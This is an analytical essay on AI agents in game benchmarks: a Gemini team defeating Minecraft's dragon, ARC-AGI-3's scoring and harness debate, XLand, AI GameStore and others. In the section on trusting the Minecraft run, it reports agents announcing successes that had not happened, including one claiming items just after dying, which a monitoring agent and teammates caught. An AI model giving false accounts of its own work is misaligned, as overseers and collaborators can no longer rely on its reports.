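On a flat map, this gives one equation for each coordinate, and the only unknowns are the distances $t_1$ and $t_2$. One throw started at $(17.5, -164.5)$ and went in the direction $(0.324, -0.946)$. Its line crossed the other throw's line about 1,280 blocks away, at $(432, -1376)$. The portal room was 43 blocks from that point.

The agent auratian then drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. A third agent, bulicame, used coordinates from its teammates to recover them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. The team had the portal open after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

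The fight took up the other half of the run, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game's data, including the number of its current behaviour phase, and wrote down rules such as approaching only while it was perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void on purpose to reset it. Players who die return to their beds in the Overworld, and the game unloads the End when no players are there, which reset the dragon. Human players also die on purpose to get home quickly, so not every death in the run was a failure.

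About 21 hours in, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon, and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. Destroying all ten took four hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes later, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

The team won 27 hours and 14 minutes after running its first program. By then, 22% of its programs had ended in an error, and its players had died 605 times, or about once every eleven minutes for each player. Faldor and colleagues estimate that the players' tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, cost about $520 at the introductory list price and $1,040 at the standard one. At the lower price, an hour of play by one agent cost less than five dollars.

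People take a median of 45 hours to complete the game's main story, according to HowLongToBeat figures cited by Faldor and colleagues. The speedrun record on a random map is under seven minutes. The four agents played for 27 hours, or about 109 player-hours in total, so the team finished in fewer hours than the typical person but probably used more total playing time.

### How far to trust one run

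Reading the win from the server log was sensible because the agents' own reports were sometimes false. One of auratian's programs announced a success that hadn't happened, and auratian retracted it two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported coming back with the twelve pieces of blaze powder, and a teammate caught the contradiction within three minutes. A fifth agent, the Observer, checked the players' claims against the record and looked for cheating. It found no cheating, and neither did the researchers when they reviewed a sample of the logs.

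The agents' standard tools included web search, so they could have looked up a guide. None of the programs they ran in the game made a network request, and no search appears in the players' chat or the Observer's report. This is reasonable but indirect evidence that they didn't look anything up, since an agent could search the web without using a Minecraft program.

The bigger limitation is that there was only one run. A set-up that wins 5% of its games has a 5% chance of winning the first, so one success rules out only success rates below 5% (at the usual 95% confidence level). This was the first launch Faldor and colleagues tried, so they at least didn't pick the best of many. Ten wins in ten runs would raise the lower limit to about 74%, the tenth root of 0.05. At the introductory price, ten runs would cost around $5,200 in players' tokens, which seems well worth spending on a result that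 people will cite as a milestone.

### Other ways to play the same game

Two hobby projects had already reported killing the dragon. Faldor and colleagues describe one as a single Claude Opus 5 agent that called 37 high-level Minecraft tools, and date its win to 15 September 2026. The other, by a programmer named Malde, combined a planner with a model that selected actions.

Malde's system played on Peaceful difficulty and on a fixed map known from speedrunning. According to the copy of the Minecraft Wiki at wiki.ronlab.site, Endermen don't appear in Peaceful worlds, so players usually buy ender pearls from villagers, and speedrunners put Peaceful runs in a separate category. The Gemini agents had to get their pearls from Endermen, on a map that nobody had scouted.

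The Claude run is harder to dismiss because it used Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage than on the Gemini team's Easy setting, and the agent had no teammates. However, it had a set of ready-made tools, while the Gemini agents wrote 42 helper functions during the run, for instance to count items or to keep a player afloat while the agent was thinking. Both systems therefore relied on a library of reusable commands, and the main difference is who wrote it. Faldor and colleagues' claim to be first depends on that difference, which is a fair distinction if the question is what agents can do without human-written game tools. Someone interested in the fighting itself might give more weight to the Claude run.

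In a very different attempt, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had GPT-6 Astra play for 141 hours by controlling a computer from the screen, as a person would, instead of calling a programming library. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any other model in the test and stored its most valuable equipment in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes near players, then blew up the chest and Astra's bed. Astra later discovered the loss and spent several hours growing potatoes.

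The article presents this as a human-like collapse of motivation. Growing food is also a fairly ordinary response to losing everything, so the behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Tom's Hardware also describes the destroyed bed as resetting progress to zero, which overstates the loss. A player who dies without a bed returns to the world's original starting point, but whatever it has built is still there.

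Tom's Hardware reported on 16 September that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any other AI system. The Claude agent had killed the dragon one day earlier, so the claim makes sense only for systems that play through a screen.

Several differences could explain why the Gemini team won and Astra didn't. One is the interface, since Faldor and colleagues say that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. The two attempts also used different models, and the Gemini agents could help one another. When auratian drowned carrying the team's twelve eyes, a teammate recovered them, whereas a single explosion ruined Astra's game. Total playing time probably wasn't the reason, since Astra played for 141 hours and the Gemini team for 109 player-hours.

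| Result | Interface | World and difficulty | Main help | Criterion and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining, 2022 | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Newly generated worlds | Online videos; rewards for items | Diamond pickaxe, in 2.5% of episodes |
| DreamerV3, 2025 | Screen, with simplified actions | Restart every 30 minutes | Rewards for items; faster mining | Diamond, after about nine days of play |
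| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 | 37 high-level tools | Normal | Ready-made tools | Dragon killed |
| Malde's agent, 2026 | Planner and action-selection model | Peaceful, fixed map | Known map; no Endermen | Dragon killed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Ordinary computer control | One long game with hostile monsters | 141 hours of play | Progress; dragon not killed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Programs through Mineflayer | Easy, random map | Hidden blocks; route planner; teammates | Dragon killed |

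All six rows come from the same open world, and people chose the target in each. No two rows differ in only one respect, so if one has a better outcome, the table can't show whether the reason was a better model or an easier set-up.

Researchers could fix this while still using Minecraft. *MineNPC-Task* (2026), which tests agents on requests from expert players, also uses Mineflayer, but under a "bounded-knowledge policy" that limits what an agent may rely on. Researchers could repeat the Gemini run with a similar restriction, giving programs only the blocks and creatures a player in that position could see. The change in time and deaths would measure how much the extra information had helped. A second repeat with one agent would measure how much teamwork had helped.

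### General capability, or knowledge of Minecraft?

People could conclude from the dragon's defeat that an agent that can beat such a long and varied game must be generally capable. They could instead conclude that the agents had simply read a great deal about Minecraft and followed a known procedure.

Some evidence supports the first conclusion. The agents ran on software made for general coding work and kept a plan going for more than a day despite hundreds of setbacks. Faldor and colleagues argue, plausibly, that complex software engineering demands the same long-horizon coding and coordination. But the run included no software engineering tasks outside the game, so it can't confirm that the skill carries over.

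Success at one long goal doesn't even establish all-round ability in Minecraft. On KradleBench, a Minecraft benchmark from November 2026, a human expert still led in combat, which is consistent with the 69 deaths to the dragon. Unlike in NetHack, where the first death would have ended the campaign, an agent in Minecraft can return to a fight as often as it likes, so winning tests persistence more than fighting skill.

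The second conclusion is right about how much the model knew. Its training had covered Mineflayer as well as the game, and Faldor and colleagues say that the run doesn't test whether the model could play a game it had never seen. Even the calculation with the two eyes is one Minecraft players have used for years. In effect, the model already had much of the knowledge that MineDojo's library was meant to provide.

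Still, knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Guides to killing the dragon were on the web long before 2026, and language-model agents had been playing Minecraft since Voyager in 2023. Faldor and colleagues report that the published results from those agents centred on Overworld goals such as diamond tools. Most likely, agents also got better at writing working programs and recovering from mistakes over a long period.

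The crystals are an even better example. Any guide to the fight explains that they heal the dragon, so the model had very probably read this many times. Yet auratian didn't raise the point and find a way to reach the crystals until more than seven hours after the team opened the portal. If the agents had only been following a recipe, they would have started with the crystals. They also had to learn things during the game, such as a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items. gyldenia, the fourth player, warned the others about it nineteen minutes in, and a function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs by all four agents.

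The most defensible reading of the run, which is close to Faldor and colleagues' own, is that general coding agents can turn extensive knowledge of a game into a day of coordinated action, at least once and with very good information about their surroundings. Researchers could begin to test how the agents would do without that knowledge by modifying Minecraft. For example, the crystals could harm the dragon instead of healing it, and the portal could need different materials. An agent that mostly follows what it has read would keep destroying the crystals, while one that checks its assumptions should notice that the dragon is losing health near them and leave them alone.

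## ARC-AGI-3: unknown games, and how the surrounding software changes the score

Even a modified Minecraft would be mostly familiar to a model that had read about the original. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem with small games written for the test. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, launched the benchmark in March 2026. Its turn-based games have no words, instructions or stated goal, and they assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can move.

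Anyone can play and study the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55 others and keeps a third, private set for its competition. It calls the 55 games semi-private because they have to pass through the model companies' servers. The companies agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time.

To find out how hard the games were, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play them, without selecting for skill at puzzles. Each person got $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed.

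### Meeting a game for the first time

One of the public games, tu93, has nine levels. A person sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has a few buttons to press. A language model gets the same grid as text, with a list of permitted actions. Neither is told that the coloured shapes form a maze, that some of the shapes are guards, or what ends the level. The player has to try an action, compare the new grid with the old one and guess at a rule.

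ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra approached this in a set-up where it could also run code. Astra began with navigation and wrote a program to solve the maze. It then added rules for combat and modelled the moving patrols. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game to detect wrong predictions.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 9 of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished it, and only 5 of 14 finished another game, wa30. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one.

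### How the score works

The metric is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

$$s = \min\left\{\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right\},$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline. An unfinished level scores 0. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level (the higher of the two middle values if their number is even).

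Suppose five people complete a level in 14, 18, 20, 27 and 40 actions, so the baseline is 20. An AI that takes 25 actions scores $(20/25)^2 = 0.64$, and one that takes 40 scores 0.25. Taking 18 actions would give 1.23, which the cap reduces to 1.15.

Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An AI that scores 1.15, 1.15, 0.64 and 0.25 on the first four levels and fails the last gets

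$$\frac{1(1.15)+2(1.15)+3(0.64)+4(0.25)+5(0)}{15} \approx 42.5\%.$$

It could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast it was, because a game's score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the average over all games.

Squaring the ratio keeps the score for random button-pressing close to zero. An AI scores 1% if it completes every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline, so a very low score can mean either that an AI failed to solve the games or that it solved them inefficiently.

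Reasoning and calls to software tools don't count as actions, so a model can consider thousands of moves before making one without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. RHAE measures how much experience of the game a player needs, which is close to what Chollet means by efficient learning, but it doesn't count the computation used.

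A score of 100% is also well above what a typical person gets. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, although giving up lowers their own scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize has already changed its scoring rule once. At launch, The Decoder reported, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize later switched to the median player and raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15. Under the old baseline, the AI that took 25 actions in the example would have scored 0.52 instead of 0.64. The higher cap lets a fast level make up for a slow one, so an AI can now score 100% on a game without matching people on every level. Both changes make high scores easier to reach, but they are far too small to explain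 the results that followed.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table combines the dates in ARC Prize's *Results* with scores from the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
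| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The provider adapter uses features that each company built to help its own models remember what they have done. *Results* doesn't say which harness produced each score, but Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably came from the adapter, since Faisal gives the model's score with the standard harness as 81.2%.

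ARC Prize released the latest standard scores on 4 December. By Faisal's account, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, while Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness, so their order depends on the harness. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the gap of about two points on the adapter could easily be luck, though the eleven-point gap on the standard harness is less likely to be.

Many news reports in September compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold improvement in under two months.

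### What a model remembers between moves

OpenAI had drawn attention to the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before they act, and ARC Prize's official harness deleted it after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 squares, so at most 42 would fit. Games can run much longer. For example, one of Astra's published notes on wa30 comes from frame 708.

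OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

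ARC Prize's provider adapter does the same two things for GPT-6 Astra. In the standard harness, Astra has to select what to write down, and its notes were very compact. In the game s5i5, where clicking controls rotates shapes and changes their length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to plan changes to the shapes in colours 8 and 10.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. These are four of them:

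| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did in the standard harness with maximum effort. Oddly, a little reasoning was worse than none in the standard harness. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps. It could also be noise, since each figure comes from a single run.

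Other groups built harnesses that do much more than preserve memory. NVIDIA (2026) reported on 21 August that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games with NVIDIA's agent system, AVO, and about 30% without it. The 30% matches the model's score on the semi-private games, so the comparison probably uses two different sets of games. That is unlikely to explain a 70-point gap, but it makes the exact gain from AVO uncertain.

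A month earlier, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, had described a harness called Schema. It has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. Schema reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, however, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the higher score, which raises the average partly through luck.

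Everyone who built these systems could study the public games first, so a perfect score on them doesn't show that a harness would do as well on games its makers had never seen. The score is still impressive, because ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones.

The competition is a better test of that because it uses private games. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* required entrants to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

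*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an open model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card, and had nine hours to play. The agent tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, which remained available when the conversation grew too long. The games differ from those in the tables, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but this small system with good memory scored about as high as frontier models on the standard harness. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, including how the team trained and compressed the model.

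### Which harness is fair?

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without those settings.

OpenAI replies that nobody uses its models with their reasoning deleted. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding software keep the reasoning, and OpenAI trained the models to work with it. A harness that deletes it measures how well the model performs with an unusual handicap. Using the same harness for every model may also handicap some more than others, since companies train their models to rely on different features.

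OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but I think it is right about the comparison with people. ARC Prize's own policy is to test humans and AI systems in the same way as far as possible. The human players could remember what they had just been thinking without having to write it down, so the provider adapter is closer to the human test. Harnesses such as AVO and Schema are further from it if they let a model write and run programs, because the human players had no such tools.

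The standard harness is still useful for comparisons between companies, as long as people understand what it adds to the test. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both solve nearly all the games when they can keep their reasoning, so the gap between them on the standard harness probably reflects how well they write notes to themselves more than how well they learn a new game. ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores, which seems the best solution.

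### What near-saturation shows

With the provider adapter, ARC-AGI-3 became saturated in less than nine months, meaning the best systems scored so high that the benchmark could no longer separate them. Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

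This is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat procedures they have read about. The semi-private games had no published guides, so Astra had to discover their rules by playing.

It is less clear how far the ability extends. Each hidden game was new, but developers had known since March that the games would use a coloured grid, simple rules and a fixed scoring formula, and they had 25 examples. They could have built thousands of similar games for training. As The Decoder notes, reinforcement learning could then reward exploration, planning and the discovery of rules.

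The higher score from such training would reflect a real improvement if the model learned to explore unfamiliar systems in general, but the score would have risen faster than that capability if the model learned only habits that suit small grid puzzles.

A little evidence supports the narrower reading. Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, roughly level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says the results are consistent with training on a particular genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains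 in reasoning, and that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all.

ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. Since the public games are harder, it expects models to score higher on the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Exposure to the public games in training could explain this, but with scores this low, so could chance success on a few levels.

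On the other side, OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game has little in common with ARC-AGI-3's coloured grids, but it is a sequel, so the model could have known a lot about the first game.

A better test would give models with widely different ARC-AGI-3 scores unfamiliar games in other formats, such as text or 3D worlds, with the same memory settings. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that the best models can learn small, stable sets of rules in this format with no more actions than people need.

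### Why ARC-AGI-4 is about invention

ARC Prize said at launch, and again after Astra's result, that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI. It explained that the games, unlike the real world, have predictable mechanics and closed-ended goals. A player has to find out what the goal is, but the designer has already chosen it and the game can detect when it has been met. The hidden games were unfamiliar, but their worlds and the criterion for success were fixed.

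ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. ARC Prize chose this target because, in its view, AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. It cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and argues that such work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including planning and memory.

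That example also shows why the gap between solving a formal problem and inventing something may be hard to define, since a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859 presumably contained some new ideas. The clearer difference is who sets the problem, because in both mathematics and ARC-AGI-3, someone other than the solver has decided what counts as a solution.

That arrangement will be hard to keep in a test of invention. If ARC Prize specifies in advance what a successful invention must do, a computer can check the answers, but developers can train for the rule, as they could for RHAE. If it doesn't, it will need another way to judge whether an idea is new and good.

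## Tests that keep producing new tasks

ARC Prize responds to a saturated benchmark by building another one. Each version takes time to make and gives developers a new fixed target, so some researchers have tried to build tests that don't run out of tasks. DeepMind's XLand uses a program to generate new worlds and goals. AI GameStore uses games that people have invented, which researchers can keep adapting. GVGAI-LLM varies a game's rules, while Alem varies the kind of teamwork a game requires and the agent's partners.

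### XLand's worlds and goals

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind described XLand in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). XLand is a 3D world of blocks and ramps, where up to three players can carry cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. An algorithm arranges the blocks, places the objects and writes the goals. A task consists of a world, a goal for each player and the programs that control the other players.

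Every goal is a combination of simple relations, such as holding an object, being near it or seeing another player. A player might have to either hold a purple sphere near a yellow one or stand near the yellow sphere while watching an opponent who isn't holding it. Hide and seek needs only one relation per player, because the seeker has to see the hider and the hider has to stay out of sight. A task lasts two minutes, or 900 time steps, and a player earns a point for each step in which its goal is met.

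These few ingredients produce an enormous number of tasks. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts, and about 200 relations can be combined into more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks. The training software chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time.

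For testing, Stooke and colleagues kept 11,746 generated tasks and 42 handwritten ones out of training. They decided against averaging the results because some tasks allow far more reward than others and would dominate the average. An average could also hide complete failure on a small group of tasks. Scoring each agent by its worst result would give every agent a zero if a single task were impossible.

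Their alternative starts by dividing an agent's reward in each game by the best that a mixture of previously trained agents could achieve. They sort these normalised scores from worst to best and record the score at each percentile from 0 to 50. If $p_k(\pi)$ is agent $\pi$'s score at the $k$th percentile, then $\pi$ is better than another agent $\pi'$ only if

$$p_k(\pi) \ge p_k(\pi')\ \text{ for every } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 50,$$

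with a strictly higher score for at least one $k$.

A steady agent that scores 0.4 on each of ten tasks has the same average as a specialist that scores 1.0 on four and 0 on the other six. The steady agent is better under this rule, because the specialist's score is 0 at every percentile up to the 50th. If the specialist learns to score 1.0 on three more tasks, its average rises to 0.7. Neither agent is then better, since the specialist leads at the 50th percentile but still scores 0 at the 10th. This result doesn't rank the two agents for a leaderboard, but it fairly describes their different strengths.

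After five generations of training, the best agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the 50th. The second figure is above 100% because the agent did better than the older agents used as the reference. The best agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and people couldn't have solved the rest either. Some of these required an agent to make an unwilling opponent hold an object. Earning some reward is a low bar, though, because the goal had to be true in only one of the 900 steps.

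### AI GameStore and the case for human games

An algorithm can fill a test with tasks that nobody cares about. Ying and colleagues would rather sample from the "Multiverse of Human Games", their name for all the games that people could invent and enjoy. They argue that people create games and pass them on partly to prepare for real challenges, so each game is a small version of some activity outside it. Together, human games should therefore exercise nearly every skill that people need. A machine that could learn any of them as well as a person, with the same time and experience, would have human-like general intelligence.

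Some evidence supports the starting point, since many animals play and researchers have linked video games to better spatial reasoning and control of attention. The next step is weaker because people also choose games for fun, and fun games may leave out dull but important abilities, such as checking a long contract for mistakes. Like every argument of this kind, it also needs evidence that skill in games carries over to other work. Human games have one clear advantage over XLand's because thousands of designers keep adding ideas that no single program contains.

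AI GameStore, which Ying and colleagues introduced in February 2026, turns such games into tests in four stages. They began with the top games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, along with 500 independent games from Steam, a shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged whether each game would work as a JavaScript program with a numerical score that people could play for a few minutes without specialist knowledge. This left 100 games.

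In the second stage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game. Automatic tests checked for bugs, and then a person played the game and described what to change. This took about 30 minutes per game. To check the results, Ying and colleagues had 25 people play adaptations and watch clips of other games. They rated the similarity of the adaptations' mechanics to the original game at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for an unrelated game.

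Three annotators then rated how much each game relied on each of seven abilities, including memory, planning and social reasoning. In the final stage, 106 people each played ten games, with one two-minute attempt at each. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played all 100 games three times.

The models were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused the game after every second of play. During each pause, the model used recent screenshots and its own notes to choose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second. Many models took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of the game.

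The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six models weren't statistically significant. On individual games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median 30–40% of the time and usually 10–30% otherwise, though they beat the median person at a few easy games.

The models did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out rules that the instructions left out. In a puzzle about sorting coloured water, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game doesn't allow. People made the same mistake but soon stopped. But the evidence on individual abilities is thin. Only four of the games depended mainly on planning and none mainly on memory, so a model that failed a game involving memory may have failed for some other reason.

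Pausing the game gave the models unlimited time to think, but it also kept them from reacting to anything that happened within a second. That limit probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because the models did about as badly in games where timing hardly mattered.

A more serious limitation is that the models all date from 2025. Ying and colleagues report one newer result, for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored 12.5% on the ten public games, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. Both the model and the harness changed, so the source of the improvement isn't clear. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to saturated between March and November 2026, so a figure of 8.5% from before that period is a poor guide to what current models can do.

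GameStore's rankings may also add little to those of other tests. Its ranking of the seven models correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on an index of AI capability. Ying and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence that their test is valid, but it could equally mean that 100 games mostly reproduced an existing ranking. Six of the models were statistically tied, so neither interpretation is well supported.

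### New rules and new partners

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 118 arcade-style games written in a video game description language, much as Schaul and colleagues proposed in 2011. A short text defines each game's rules and levels, so a person or a program can quickly write new ones. At each step, the software gives a language model the rules in English and the screen as a grid of characters. The model then picks an action without any record of its earlier moves.

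GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, won 10.27% of its attempts across all 118 games. Li and colleagues also compared nine models on six games, with 25 attempts at each. None of the nine won Boulder Dash, in which players dig tunnels under falling rocks. An older program that searches through possible moves won it 56% of the time. Giving six of the models a history of their moves made no statistically reliable difference.

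The most useful result comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, because Li and colleagues tested both program-generated and human-designed levels with the same rules and similar grid sizes.

| Player | Wins on generated levels | Wins on human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 56% | 24% |
| o3-mini | 52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 4% |
| Search program (olets) | 24% | 0% |

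The human levels generally require longer plans and more care to avoid moves that can't be undone. These models are no longer the best available, so the win rates are probably out of date. Even so, the gap between the two columns shows that an endless supply of levels can leave out the difficult ones. A million more levels from the same generator might not have revealed how badly Gemini 3 Flash would do on the human set.

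A test can also require new forms of teamwork. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduces Alem, a survival game in which a team of agents explores, makes tools and fights monsters. Many earlier games generate a new map for every attempt but always require the same kind of cooperation, so agents can learn one pattern and repeat it. Alem therefore also randomizes the teamwork required. For example, two agents may have to mine a block at the same moment in one attempt, while in the next, one may have to start the job and another finish it within a few steps.

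This makes what a model has read about similar games less useful. Alem is based on an existing game, Craftax. When Tessera and colleagues gave the model Gemma 4 31B the full rules of Craftax but not Alem's teamwork rules, it earned 0.7% of the available coordination reward. With Alem's rules and hints about particular targets, it earned 8.8%.

The 13 language models in the study earned an average of 6.2% of the maximum total reward on the hardest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 15.4%. It earned 17.5% of the coordination reward, almost the same as the 17.6% for agents that had trained for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 was second-best at ordinary tasks such as gathering and crafting, at 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% for coordination. Three of the researchers, playing as a team, reached 22.1% of the total in 455 of the 10,000 permitted steps. This is a rough comparison because they played only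 one session and knew the game well.

Coordination also depended on which models played together and which role each took, effects that would not show up in a test that only pairs a model with itself. Tessera and colleagues formed six teams of three different models and compared each with the average for the same models playing alongside copies of themselves. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although five did better at ordinary tasks. One trio's coordination score rose from 5.0% to 8.6% when its members swapped roles.

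Opponents can renew a test in a similar way. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a benchmark in which models play chess against one another, so it gets harder as the models improve. Such a test is hard to saturate, but the rules of chess never change, so stronger opponents make it harder without making it broader.

### Turning many results into one score

A test with thousands of tasks produces thousands of results, and the method of combining them can decide which agent comes out ahead. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, made this choice explicit for Crafter, a simple 2D game modelled on Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, which range from collecting wood to finding a diamond. If $s_i$ is the percentage of attempts in which an agent unlocks achievement $i$, its score is

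$$S = \sqrt[22]{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_{22})}\; - 1 .$$

The score is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each percentage so that a single zero doesn't reduce the score to zero. Hafner chose it because finding a diamond 1% of the time instead of never is a meaningful advance, while collecting wood 95% of the time instead of 90% isn't. The improvement on diamonds doubles the product under the root, while the improvement on wood raises it by about 5%.

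The effect on the final score is large. An agent that always unlocks half of the achievements and never unlocks the others scores $\sqrt{101}-1 \approx 9$, while an agent that unlocks each achievement in half of its attempts scores 50, although the plain average is 50 for both. An agent that unlocks each achievement in 10% of its attempts scores 10, slightly more than the agent that always unlocks half of them.

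That ranking makes sense for research on exploration, which was Hafner's interest, but someone who needed an agent to do eleven jobs without fail would choose the other agent. The size of the gap also depends on the unit. The same formula would give the two agents about 41% and 50% if success rates were entered as fractions instead of percentages, because it adds 1 to each rate, and that makes much more difference when the rate can't exceed 1.

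Hafner also warned that the score could rank agents trained to earn reward differently than reward does, since they optimise the score only indirectly. In his own results, the standard learning algorithm Rainbow earned more reward than another, PPO (5.0 against 4.2), but had a lower score (4.3 against 4.6), although both differences are within the margin of error. Researchers still use the formula, for instance in *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of tools for building agents in Crafter.

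GameStore's 8.5% is also a geometric mean. Ying and colleagues set the human median in each game to 100 and raised any model score below 1 to 1 before combining the games. To show the floor's influence, the table compares an imaginary agent that scores 0 in 40 games and 20 in each of the other 60 with one that scores 5 in every game.

| Method | Zero in 40 games, 20 in 60 | 5 in all 100 games |
|---|---|---|
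| Median | 20 | 5 |
| Plain average | 12 | 5 |
| Geometric mean, floor of 1 | 6.0 | 5 |
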